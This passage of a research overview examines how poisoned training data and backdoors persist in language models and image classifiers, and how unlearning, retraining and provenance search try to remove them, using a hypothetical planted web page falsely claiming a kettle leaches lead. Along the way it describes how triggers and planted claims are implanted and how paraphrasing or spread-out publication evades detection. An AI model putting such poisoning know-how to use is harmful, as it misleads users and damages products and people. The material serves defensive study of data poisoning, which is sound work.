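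The form of the planted text also matters, so this can't be the whole explanation. Hu and colleagues compared training on sample conversations that acted out the harmful behaviour with training on prose that stated it as a fact. With the stronger trigger, the largest model produced the command on 3.2% of prompts after training on the conversations and 92.7% after training on the prose. They suggest that sample conversations teach a response pattern, which clean conversations easily overwrite, while statements teach something more like a belief, which a model can use in situations that the documents never showed.

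On that view, how long an effect lasts depends on whether the model has learned a habit or a fact, and a backdoor can be either. The planted texts in Graf and colleagues' experiment were questions with answers, closer to sample conversations than to factual articles, which may be why their effect faded. The kettle page is written as a factual report, so if the explanation is right, its claim about lead could last longer than the preference for Citroen did. No one has compared the two forms for ordinary product claims.

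Clean data doesn't always weaken a backdoor, either. Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, then continued pretraining it on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that the wrong clean data can make a backdoor stronger. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests for the name of a bird. Each request included the name Michael, and each answer was a long-outdated bird name. Earlier research had shown that training on such answers can make a model talk like someone from the 19th century. With these 600 examples alone, only 8.1% of the model's answers to Michael on other subjects sounded old-fashioned. After the researchers added 20,000 examples with other users' names and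 modern bird names, the figure rose to 71.9%, while answers to other people stayed mostly normal.

The proposed explanation is that the first 600 examples don't show whether the old-fashioned style goes with bird questions or with Michael, and the clean examples resolve this because they contain the same questions without him. Adding unrelated material, by contrast, weakened such effects. This was fine-tuning, with far more concentrated data than a web crawl, but it suggests caution about diluting planted content. Adding thousands of accurate pages about other kettles might strengthen the model's association of lead with Tarnbrook in particular. Accurate pages about Tarnbrook kettles would contradict the claim directly.

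### When the answer recovers but the story stays

False claims don't need a trigger to affect a model. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied how further training changes the effect of such claims. They trained eight existing models, from 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". After this training, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons.

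The researchers then continued training some of the models on clean text that didn't mention the affected countries. This did not help, and in one set of runs the number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. But training on the true statements made the models prefer the right capitals again.

The corrected models' decisions did not always recover. The researchers devised a game in which a simple program tries to pick a country's capital from eight cards by asking the model yes-or-no questions. In one experiment, where the false statements had replaced the true ones in the training data, the corrected models led the program to the right card only 10.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Models that had never seen the false statements but received the same corrective training scored 88.4%.

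The damage was much smaller when models were trained on the false and true statements together, which is closer to what happens on the web. Those models scored 82.7% after correction. Both results come from a few runs of a small model, and the corrective training harmed some other models, so the results suggest a risk but don't reliably show its size.

The same researchers also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people for various fire offences, and had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. In 15 of 36 answers about the fires, models trained on the posts stated that there had been arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183.

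When the researchers asked directly how many people had been charged, 22 of 48 replies gave the exact planted number at first, but only 3 of 48 did after further training. The models still tended to give numbers that were far too high. The posts did not cause all of this, since models trained on neutral text often overestimated too. In a separate test, the researchers kept the correct figure of 24 but described the cases as arrests for arson, and 58.3% of answers repeated the claim about arrests.

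A numerical detail can therefore disappear from a model while the accusation remains. If the kettle page gives a precise lead level, a developer might find that its model no longer repeats the figure and conclude that the page no longer affects it. The model could still advise people not to buy a Tarnbrook kettle.

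## Can unlearning remove poisoned data when all of it has been identified?

Suppose a developer has found every copy of the kettle page in its training data. This is the easiest case for machine unlearning, because the developer knows exactly what to remove. Even so, most of the methods that researchers have tested leave part of the poison's effect in the model, damage the model, or do both. But one simple method restored most of the accuracy lost to a broad attack, and newer methods weaken backdoors considerably with a small fraction of the computation needed for retraining.

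### What counts as success

Researchers call the documents to remove the forget set and the rest of the training data the retain set. Exact removal has to match retraining on the retain set alone, while approximate unlearning only has to come close. The usual way to define "close" comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation can reveal about any one record. An unlearning method $U$ meets the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ standard if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

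$$\Pr[U(\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}), \mathcal{D}_f) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}_r) \in S] + \delta$$

and the inequality also holds with the two probabilities swapped.

As before, $\mathcal{A}$ is the training procedure, $\mathcal{D}$ the full training data, $\mathcal{D}_f$ the forget set and $\mathcal{D}_r$ the retain set. $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D})$ is the poisoned model, the left side describes that model after unlearning, and $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}_r)$ is the retrained reference. $S$ can be any group of models, such as those whose answers to most users include the claim that Tarnbrook kettles leach lead. $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ allows a small additional difference. If retraining produces such a model 2% of the time, then with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$ unlearning may produce one at most about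 2.3% of the time ($1.105 \times 0.02 + 0.001$). When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, removal is exact.

Because the inequality has to hold for every $S$, an experiment can show that a method fails the standard but can't show that it passes. If a trigger works on 90% of the adjusted models and 5% of the retrained ones, the method fails for any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. If the trigger stops working, some other test might still tell the two groups apart. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, uses a looser goal that only requires the adjusted model's outputs to be as close as possible to the retrained model's.

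It is tempting to check instead whether the model can still repeat the forgotten text. But a retrained model can often predict text it has never seen. If the kettle page includes the sentence "Fill the kettle with fresh water", any decent model will guess the last word. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, prove a version of this for forget sets chosen at random:

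$$\Pr\bigl(|\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{forget}}| \ge t\bigr) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

The left side is the chance that a retrained model's accuracy on the $n$ forgotten examples differs from its accuracy on new examples by at least $t$. With 1,000 examples, the chance of a gap of at least five percentage points is at most about 1.3%. An adjusted model whose accuracy is lower on the forgotten examples by much more than this has therefore moved away from the reference. Poisoned documents are not a random sample, so the bound doesn't apply to them directly, but they usually contain plenty of ordinary text.

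The opposite mistake is also possible. *Position* (2026), an essay on how loosely researchers use the term "machine unlearning", points out that people who poison data usually want an indirect effect, such as a backdoor, and don't need the model to memorise anything. A model that can't quote the kettle page might still advise people against the kettle.

### How the approximate methods work

The most thorough test of unlearning on poisoned data is *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025; revised January 2026), which compared eight methods.

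The simplest method is to keep training on clean data, called the retain set. Each step is the usual small update, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta g_r$, where $g_r$ is the gradient on the retain set only. The reasoning is that a small forget set can't have moved the best weights very far, so a little more training should undo the shift. A noisy version adds random numbers to the gradient at every step.

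Gradient ascent computes the gradient on the poisoned examples (the forget set) and reverses its sign, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta g_f$, so that the model gets worse at predicting them. For the kettle page, each step makes "lead" less likely after "the Tarnbrook kettle leaches". The formula has no built-in stopping point, and a model trained this way for too long ends up writing nonsense. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which applies ascent to models that summarise text, describes some typical safeguards: steps a tenth the size of those in fine-tuning, no more than 50 of them, and a return to the last saved version if quality on clean text falls below 95% of its original level. Another method, NegGrad+, protects the model by descending on clean data at the same time as it ascends on poisoned data, with nearly all the weight on the clean data.

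A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and two of the methods change only the last few (three in this study). One resets the weights in those layers to fresh starting values and trains them again on the retain set. The other continues training them from their existing values. Both methods save computation, but any changes the poison made in the earlier layers remain.

SCRUB works with two copies of the model. The poisoned model becomes a fixed "teacher", and the software trains a "student" to agree with it on clean examples and disagree with it on poisoned ones. In symbols, it minimises

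$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(T \,\|\, S) + \ell\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(T \,\|\, S)\bigr]$$

Here $T$ and $S$ are the teacher's and student's predictions, $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how far apart they are, $\ell$ is the student's ordinary prediction error, and each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the examples in that set. The last term rewards any disagreement with the teacher. A retrained model would probably still agree with the teacher about much of the text in a poisoned document, so this term can easily push the student too far from the teacher.

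Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) requires no further training. For each weight, SSD estimates how much the model's predictions depend on it, both on the forget set ($f_i$) and on the training data as a whole ($d_i$). If $f_i > \alpha d_i$, it multiplies the weight by $\lambda d_i / f_i$ or 1, whichever is smaller. With $\alpha = 3$ and $\lambda = 1$, a weight with $f_i = 8$ and $d_i = 2$ shrinks to a quarter of its size. SSD works best if the poison's effect is concentrated in a few weights that do little else.

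### What the eight methods achieved

Pawelczyk and colleagues gave each method every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. For the tests, they trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, for 100 passes over CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes. They also took GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 355 million parameters that had already been pretrained, and fine-tuned it for ten passes on 25,000 IMDb film reviews to classify each as positive or negative. In most runs, between 1.5% and 2.5% of the data was poisoned.

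In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker tries to make the model worse at everything. To carry out this attack, the researchers altered 750, 1,000 or 1,250 of the training pictures, then measured the model's accuracy on new pictures.

| | 750 poisoned pictures | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 81.67% | 77.20% | 69.62% |
| Further training on clean data | 87.71% | 87.57% | 86.69% |
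| SCRUB | 85.48% | 85.45% | 84.15% |
| Last layers, training continued | 71.20% | 72.69% | 63.80% |
| Last layers, retrained from scratch | 49.90% | 50.65% | 43.26% |
| Gradient ascent; NegGrad+ | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Retrained reference | 89.24% | 89.24% | 89.24% |

Further training on clean data regained about 80% of the lost accuracy in the first column and 87% in the last, which would probably satisfy a developer who only wanted to restore the model's general quality. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB "completely fails" against this attack, but that seems too harsh, since it regained at least half of the lost accuracy. The two last-layer methods made the model worse than the poison had, and gradient ascent and NegGrad+ reduced it to random guessing. The researchers set no limit on how much the attack could change each picture, and they acknowledge that a real attacker might be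 more constrained.

The results were worse for attacks with a narrow aim. In the targeted attack, altered pictures teach the classifier to mislabel one particular image. Further training on clean data kept the classifier accurate but typically left the mislabelling in place. Gradient ascent removed some of it but lowered accuracy by well over ten percentage points. These results rest on fewer cases than the others because the attack worked on only about 30% of the images the researchers tried to target, leaving nothing to unlearn for the rest.

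The researchers planted a backdoor in GPT-2 by changing the labels on 355 training reviews that mentioned Disney, which made the word "Disney" a trigger. None of the methods they tried on the model removed the backdoor. Retraining the last three layers damaged the model so much that it could no longer write the label at all, and its accuracy fell to zero.

The kettle page is more like these narrow attacks than the indiscriminate one, because it changes what a model says about one product without measurably affecting the model's general quality. A developer could therefore fully restore benchmark accuracy and still have a chatbot that warns people about lead.

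### The Gaussian noise test

The fourth kind of poison does no harm and is there purely for measurement. The experimenter adds random noise $\xi$ to a picture $x$, drawing a separate number for every pixel value from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The model trains on $x + \xi$, and the experimenter keeps a record of $\xi$. After unlearning, the experimenter goes back to the clean picture and computes $g$, the direction in which small changes to its pixels would most increase the model's error. The test then measures how well that direction lines up with the old noise:

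$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi \rangle}{\sigma \, \|g\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the two lists of numbers multiplied entry by entry and summed, and $\|g\|$ is the length of $g$. If nothing in the model depends on $\xi$, $I$ follows a standard normal distribution, so its average over many pictures is about 0. Training on the noise shifts that average. In one example with 750 pictures, the shift was 0.346 in the poisoned model and 0.234 after unlearning by noisy descent, so roughly two-thirds of the trace survived. Chance alone would move the average by only about 0.04, and the shift for fresh noise that the model had never trained on was 0.013.

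The researchers also turned $I$ into a yes-or-no test, with the threshold set so that the test wrongly flagged 1% of noise patterns that the classifier had not trained on. The test flagged 2.8% of the poisoned pictures before unlearning, and should flag 1% after perfect unlearning. Further training on clean data left the figure at 2.8%. Noisy descent came closest to 1%, at 1.5%, but its accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 89.9% for the retrained model. Gradient ascent reached 1.8%, but accuracy fell to 62.1%. On GPT-2, noisy descent came close to the ideal when 2.5% of the reviews carried noise, but accuracy dropped from 88.5% to 81.4%.

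Nobody could plant this kind of poison through a web page. For text, the researchers had to add the noise to the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, because a letter can't be changed by a small random amount. The test is useful because the experimenter knows exactly which pattern to look for.

An ordinary membership inference test lacks this advantage. It uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a particular example was in the training data. The simplest version checks whether the model's error on that example is unusually low. Most of the eight methods appeared to pass a test of this kind, but this meant very little, because at a 1% false alarm rate the test could hardly detect the examples in the poisoned model even before unlearning. Many stronger membership tests require training hundreds of extra models for comparison, whereas the Gaussian test needs a single training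 run.

### Why poison is harder to remove than ordinary data

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, poisoned examples may move the weights further than ordinary ones. To check this, they trained a simple classifier on features from ResNet-18 and compared the effect of removing 384 poisoned examples with that of removing 384 random clean ones. The poisoned examples had moved the weights much further. A method with a tenth of the original computing may have too few steps to move them back.

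The second reason concerns direction, and it is easiest to see in a linear model, which predicts $\langle w, x \rangle$ for an input $x$. Leaving aside a constant factor, the gradient on $n$ clean examples is

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(\langle w, x_i \rangle - y_i\bigr)\, x_i$$

where $y_i$ is the correct answer for example $i$. This is a sum of multiples of the clean inputs, so a training step can move $w$ only along directions in which those inputs lie. If the poison pushed $w$ in a direction at right angles to all of them, the clean gradient can't undo any of that push, however long training continues. The researchers built an artificial dataset of 10,000 points and added 1,000 poisoned ones. The gradient from clean data turned out to be almost at right angles to the correction that the model needed.

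This would also help explain why ordinary training on clean text often leaves backdoors in place. But it doesn't fully explain the results, because the poison in the artificial dataset was the indiscriminate kind, against which further training on clean data worked best in the main experiments. The two findings are compatible, since a model's accuracy can recover without its weights returning to where they would have been without the poison. Still, something besides the direction of the shift must also affect which attacks survive. Both explanations also come from models far simpler than a chatbot.

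If the second explanation is right, a developer can't rely on clean data alone and has to use the poisoned examples in the correction, as gradient ascent does, but that approach also has a problem.

### How gradient ascent goes wrong

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues trace the trouble to overlap between the forget set and the retain set. Their simplest case is a model with one weight $w$, where every example teaches the same lesson. Combined descent and ascent minimises

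$$L(w) = \underbrace{e^{-w}}_{\text{error on retain set}} - \underbrace{e^{-w}}_{\text{error on forget set}} + \frac{\lambda}{2} w^2$$

The two error terms cancel, leaving only the last term, a standard penalty on large weights, which pulls $w$ down to zero. Retraining would have kept the first term and dropped the second. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the original and retrained weights are both about 1.75, since the model can still learn the same thing from the remaining examples. Leaving the model alone would therefore have kept it closer to the retrained model than unlearning did.

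Something similar could happen with the kettle page. Besides the false claim about lead, it probably includes the facts that Tarnbrook makes kettles and that kettles boil water. A retrained model would learn these facts from unpoisoned pages in the retain set, but gradient ascent on the whole kettle page trains the model against them as well as the false claim.

To see how much this matters in practice, the researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. In most settings, ascent either barely changed the models or badly damaged them. For one forget set, with 0.2% of the data, some runs got closer to the retrained models without much damage, but they used about a quarter of the computing needed for full retraining.

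When the forget set was only ten random pictures, some runs appeared to succeed with little compute. But the right step size and stopping point could be found only by comparing the results with the retrained models, which a developer who is using unlearning to avoid retraining doesn't have. The safeguards in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* can't replace those models, because a check on clean text shows when the model is getting worse but not when the poison is gone.

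These experiments made models forget ordinary pictures, not poisoned ones. Poisoned data should overlap less with honest data than a random sample does, particularly if it uses an unusual trigger, so gradient ascent may work better against it.

### Newer methods and larger models

Tests on larger language models give some support to that. Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *RapidUn*, fine-tuned Meta's eight-billion-parameter model Llama-3-8B on about 8,000 instructions and replies. They had poisoned 799 of these by adding a trigger phrase to the instruction and replacing the reply with science fiction, such as a statement that people can acquire Bitcoin only by telepathy. Their method received only about 40 of the poisoned examples and about 120 clean ones, less data than the eight methods in the earlier study received.

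RapidUn first estimates how strongly each of these examples influences the others. It then combines ascent on the poisoned examples with descent on the clean ones, as earlier methods do, but gives each example its own weight. Broadly, a poisoned example counts for more if it strongly influences other poisoned examples and has little influence on clean ones. RapidUn changes only a small set of added parameters, known as LoRA adapters, and leaves the original model unchanged.

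The next table gives the share of test prompts on which a trigger still produced science fiction. "New triggers" are variants that the poisoned data did not contain. Perplexity is measured on clean text, and lower is better.

| | Original triggers | New triggers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 84.4% | 46.2% | 50.5 |
| Ascent and descent, equal weights | 25.3% | 13.2% | 45.3 |
| RapidUn | 15.3% | 9.6% | 44.6 |
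| Retrained reference | 5.0% | 4.5% | 30.6 |

Combining gradient ascent and descent produced most of the effect even with equal weights. That is a much better result than Pawelczyk and colleagues got with gradient ascent or NegGrad+ on GPT-2. A trigger followed by a bizarre reply may be unusually easy to separate from honest data. Still, the original triggers worked three times as often after RapidUn as in the retrained reference, and the adjusted model was clearly worse at predicting clean text.

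On a larger dataset of 57,000 examples, RapidUn was 77 times faster than retraining, taking about eight minutes instead of ten hours, but it was much less effective. It lowered the success rate of the original triggers by 29 percentage points, while retraining lowered it by almost 97. Zhao and colleagues say their results don't establish that RapidUn is equivalent to retraining.

A different approach is to add a second backdoor on purpose. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 115 experiments in which a defender fine-tuned an agent to respond harmlessly to a trigger the defender had chosen. This alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Then training the agent to forget the new trigger removed almost all of the rest. The defender didn't need the poisoned examples, so the method would also suit a developer who hasn't found them.

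### Poison that arrives in pretraining

In all these tests on language models, the poison arrived during fine-tuning. GPT-2 had already learned English when it saw the Disney reviews, which were a noticeable part of a small dataset and among the last things it trained on. A model usually sees a planted web page during pretraining, as one of billions, and then trains on a lot of other text. The 250 documents that gave Souly and colleagues' largest model a backdoor made up a share of its training data about one ten-thousandth as large as the share Pawelczyk and colleagues poisoned. No simple rule converts results from one setting to the other. The computing budget doesn't carry over well either, because using 10% of a leading model's pretraining computation to remove one page would be very expensive.

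Even when a model's pretraining data is public, researchers often add the poison after pretraining. For example, *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes tests with OLMo 2 in which 5,000 poisoned instructions beginning with "Howdy!" come from a separate dataset. The researchers used the public pretraining data to confirm that it did not contain these instructions.

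Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested poison from pretraining in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They used Gaperon, a family of French and English models whose developers had deliberately included two backdoors in the pretraining data. The trigger for one backdoor makes the model switch to French, and the trigger for the other makes it switch to German. Bouger and colleagues worked from the triggers, not the poisoned documents, but a developer who had identified all the documents could find the triggers in them.

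To remove the backdoors, the researchers inserted the trigger into ordinary English web text after 25 to 50 words and left the rest unchanged, so that the model learned to continue in English. Only 1% of the training samples contained the trigger, and training lasted 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens. In the eight-billion-parameter Gaperon model, removing either backdoor also removed the other. In a comparison run on Llama 3.1 8B, with backdoors added after its original pretraining, the same training without any triggers left the backdoors working. This again suggests that clean data has to involve the trigger in some way to remove a backdoor.

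However, two backdoors that made the models write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", usually survived the removal of other backdoors. All the triggers the researchers designed consisted of three unusual words, so the models may have learned to ignore that pattern in general, and a different kind of trigger might survive. The researchers measured how often the triggers worked. That rate could fall to zero in a model that is otherwise quite different from a retrained one, so it doesn't show whether a backdoor was removed or just suppressed.

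The kettle page has no trigger that a model could learn to ignore. The closest evidence for such a case comes from Wei and colleagues, whose Hubble models include an eight-billion-parameter model trained with book passages and biographies inserted in its pretraining data, and a twin trained without them. They tested three unlearning methods on texts that the first model had seen 256 times each. The methods were supposed to remove half of these texts and preserve the other half. The twin showed how a model performs on texts it has never seen.

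None of the three reached the target. They weakened the model's memory of the texts to be forgotten, but also damaged its memory of the similar texts it was meant to keep and its performance on other text. The inserted texts were not poison, and the kettle page would be unlikely to appear 256 times. But unlearning that page would be most likely to damage the model's memory of the texts most similar to it, which are honest ones about kettles, including any that say a Tarnbrook kettle is safe.

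## What if only some of the planted documents can be found?

Suppose a developer finds 100 pages claiming that Tarnbrook kettles leach lead but misses 400 others that make the same claim in different words. Removing every trace of the 100 from the model may not change its answers about the kettles. Even retraining from scratch without them can fail, because the new model learns the claim from the other 400. Researchers have removed one kind of backdoor from image classifiers after identifying only a tenth of the poisoned examples, but nobody appears to have done the same for a false claim in a language model.

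### Removing the pages or removing the claim

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) that researchers use "unlearning" for two different goals. They propose "untraining" for removing the influence of the examples on a list, and would keep "unlearning" for removing the whole pattern that those examples represent, including examples that aren't on the list.

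Each goal has its own reference model. If $\mathcal{D}_f$ is the set of pages the developer has found and $\mathcal{D}_p$ is the set of all pages that make the claim, the references are

$$\text{untraining: } \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{D}_f) \qquad\qquad \text{unlearning: } \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{D}_p)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is again the training procedure and $\mathcal{D}$ the full training data. When the developer has found everything, the two are the same.

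If only 100 of the 500 pages are found, the untraining reference has still trained on 400 pages about lead in Tarnbrook kettles, so it will probably give the same answers as the original model. A method could then achieve nearly perfect untraining by doing nothing. Triantafillou and colleagues explain this with a memorisation score, which measures how much training on an example changes a model's success on that example. If models trained with a kettle page complete its claim correctly 91% of the time, and models trained without it do so 90% of the time, the page's score is only 0.01, because models can learn the claim just as well from the other pages.

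A membership inference test can be misleading here. It may find no sign that the 100 pages were in the training data, which is the right result for untraining, while the model still warns people about lead. Triantafillou and colleagues also discuss research in which gradient ascent stopped a model from producing a target sentence but left it able to produce paraphrases. Making one wording less likely makes others more likely, so the model might write "releases lead" instead of "leaches lead".

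Unlearning in their stricter sense is harder to specify, because 100 pages don't determine which pattern to remove. The pages share a claim about Tarnbrook, but they may also share the subject of metals in drinking water and the format of a laboratory report. A method must generalise enough to remove the paraphrases' influence, but if it generalises too much, it could erase true reports about lead in other kettles.

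### Experiments with incomplete lists

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested what happens when a developer has identified only part of the bad data. In one experiment, they added a small white pattern to 1% of an image classifier's training pictures (500 of 50,000 in CIFAR-10) and gave those pictures the same label, so that the pattern would trigger that label. They then gave several removal methods between 10% and 100% of the altered pictures, chosen at random, and measured how well each repaired model labelled new pictures containing the pattern.

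When the researchers had found fewer than 80% of the altered pictures, retraining without the ones they had found brought no improvement. Even finding 80% was not enough, and left 100 altered pictures in the CIFAR-10 data. The results were similar when the researchers altered only 100 pictures to begin with, or 0.2% of the data, so 100 are evidently enough to teach the model the trigger.

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which shrinks the weights that are unusually important to the pictures it is told to forget, removed the backdoor when only 10% of the altered pictures had been identified. It worked where retraining failed because it doesn't train on the remaining data, which still contains the unidentified altered pictures. But it lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by an average of 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

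The researchers also tested a different kind of bad data by swapping the labels on half of the cats and half of the dogs. This time SSD brought no improvement, while retraining helped steadily more as the share of bad data identified grew. A developer who didn't know how the data had been manipulated could easily choose the wrong method.

*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) reduced two of these methods' weaknesses by modifying SSD to estimate each weight's importance more reliably and to stop sooner. The developer can't use accuracy on the remaining training data to decide when to stop, because that data still includes undiscovered poisoned pictures with false labels. As the trigger stops working, the model no longer matches those labels and appears to make more mistakes. Potion changes more and more weights until accuracy on the known poisoned pictures, measured against their false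 labels, drops below a fifth of its starting level.

The table shows averages over tests with 0.2%, 1% or 2% of the data poisoned. "Repaired" means the share of trigger pictures that the model labels correctly, compared with a model retrained without any poison.

| Method | Repaired with 10% to 100% of the poison known | Change in ordinary accuracy (percentage points) | Repaired with one example known |
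|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 18.2% | 0 | 18.2% |
| Retraining without the known poison | 40.7% | 0.0 | 19.5% |
| SSD | 83.4% | −5.7 | 18.2% |
| Potion | 93.7% | −1.4 | 68.0% |

The last figure is impressive, though it varied widely between tests. In principle, someone who found a single poisoned picture could remove much of the backdoor without finding the others.

### Why a repeated pattern is easier to cut out

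Potion's success depends on how much the poisoned examples have in common, which Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) call "regularity" in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*. Pictures with the same trigger and the same false label are highly regular. Randomly mislabelled pictures have low regularity because the model has to memorise each one as a separate exception. Pictures of cats and dogs with their labels swapped are somewhere in between.

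A model seems to store a regular pattern in relatively few weights. Goel and colleagues divided each weight's importance to the poisoned pictures by its importance to the rest of the data. A few weights had ratios of around 800 with the trigger, while none reached 200 with the swapped labels. Shrinking those few weights can therefore disable a trigger, and any handful of poisoned examples will be enough to identify them. Random mistakes are probably spread over many weights that the model also uses for other things, and attempts to remove the mistakes with Potion badly damaged models.

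Although a regular pattern is the easiest kind to remove from an existing model, it is the hardest to keep out of a new one trained on data that still contains some of the planted pictures. A few remaining trigger pictures can teach the new model to misread every picture with the trigger, including ones it has never seen, whereas a leftover mislabelled cat mostly affects the model's answer for that one cat.

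REM was designed for both kinds. It adds temporary neurons to the model, trains the model so that the bad examples' influence collects in those neurons, and then discards them. In tests on all three kinds of bad data, where between 10% and 100% of 1,000 corrupted pictures were known, REM restored the correct label for 81% of the corrupted pictures, compared with 54% for retraining and 49% for Potion.

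Five hundred paraphrases about the Tarnbrook kettle share one claim but few exact words, so it is hard to judge how regular they are. If the model stores the claim in much the same way regardless of wording, 100 pages might be enough to locate it. But these experiments all used image classifiers, and most of them gave each method a random sample of the bad data. A developer is more likely to have found the obvious copies, which may not help much in locating what the model learned from the subtle ones. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) makes the general claim that existing methods degrade rapidly when less than 80% of the manipulated data is known. That claim is too broad, since SSD and Potion removed a trigger with far less.

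### What a 90% clean-up leaves behind

If a developer finds and deletes a share $r$ of $N$ poisoned documents, the number left is

$$n = N(1 - r)$$

Deleting 90% of 5,000 documents leaves 500, twice the 250 that were sufficient for a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment. A model retrained on the cleaned data could have the same backdoor as the old one. To get down to $T$ documents, the developer has to find at least $1 - T/N$ of them:

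| Poisoned documents | Left after deleting 90% | Share to find to leave 250 | Share to find to leave 100, too few in that experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 50% | 80% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 95% | 98% |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 99.5% | 99.8% |

An attacker who plants ten times as many documents makes the search much more demanding, even if each document is as easy to find as before.

The threshold of 250 may not apply to planted beliefs. Unlike a trigger, the claim about Tarnbrook competes with honest pages, and the ratio of planted to honest pages may matter more than the number of planted ones. Suppose there are 2,000 honest pages and the clean-up cuts the planted pages from 5,000 to 500. That turns a five-to-two majority of planted pages into a four-to-one majority of honest ones. But if the brand is so obscure that only ten honest pages exist, the remaining 500 planted pages still outnumber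 them by fifty to one.

A belief can also weaken gradually. A model might become less confident about the lead, or mention it in fewer answers, so a partial clean-up could help more against a false claim than against a trigger. No published experiment seems to measure how many pages it takes to plant a claim about a product, or how many a developer would then have to remove.

### Searching for the rest

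The obvious first step is a text search for "Tarnbrook". To trace a model's exact words, a developer could use a tool like the one in *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), which searches trillions of training tokens for passages identical to parts of the model's output. This works well for copied sentences, but every changed word breaks the match into shorter pieces, and short pieces turn up in many unrelated documents.

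*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured this effect on code in which names had been changed. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of seven tokens but scored 30 to 45 points lower on snippets longer than 15 tokens. The scores are on a 100-point scale that rewards ranking the true source near the top of the results.

Altered copies are common in training data. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) examined passages in The Pile, a public training dataset. Of the passages that appeared 32 times, one in ten also had more than 32 copies with small changes. For that tenth, a search for exact copies would miss more than half of the copies. Near-duplicate detection such as MinHash catches many altered copies, but it rarely catches a full rewrite.

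To find rewritten versions of a planted document, a developer can compare meanings instead of words. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (Ran, Xie and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with the sentence "The cat is sleeping on the blanket". A comparison that relied mainly on shared words ranked a blanket advertisement mentioning a sleepy cat above "Feline dozing on coverlet", while a comparison based on meaning reversed the order. But in the kettle case, a search by meaning will also return articles debunking the story, since they discuss the same claim.

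Software that tries to recognise planted text by its style is not yet good at telling it from genuine text. *RAGuard* (2026) tested a classifier on pairs of genuine and poisoned passages from a chatbot's document collection. On one dataset it caught only about 23% of the poisoned passages, because many were subtle rewrites of genuine ones. The reported accuracy implies that it also wrongly flagged about 4% of the genuine passages. At those rates it would find about 115 of the 500 kettle pages and wrongly flag about 40 million documents in a dataset of a billion.

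Provenance, the record of where each document came from, can help identify planted documents when their wording doesn't. Pages on the same site, from the same author account or built from the same unusual template may come from the same attacker. Crawl dates can show when the claim first appeared and which pages arrived with it. A sudden burst of pages about a little-known kettle would look suspicious, like the 73 reports the fake think tank published in two days. But a crawl date only shows when the crawler visited, and an attacker can spread publication over a year.

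A developer can get a rough idea of how many pages are still missing by searching in two independent ways, as ecologists do when they estimate animal populations. If a text search finds 100 planted pages, a search by site finds 80, and 16 pages appear in both lists, then

$$\hat{N} = \frac{100 \times 80}{16} = 500$$

The text search found 16 of the 80 pages on the other list, or 20%, so it probably found about 20% of all the planted pages. But both searches tend to find the same pages, the ones that are easy to find. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low, so the estimate is better treated as a minimum.

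### Tracing an answer back to its documents

Influence estimation starts from the model's behaviour. The developer gives the model a question that produces the false answer, then estimates which training documents made that answer more likely. One basic method compares two gradients:

$$s_i = \langle g_q, g_i \rangle$$

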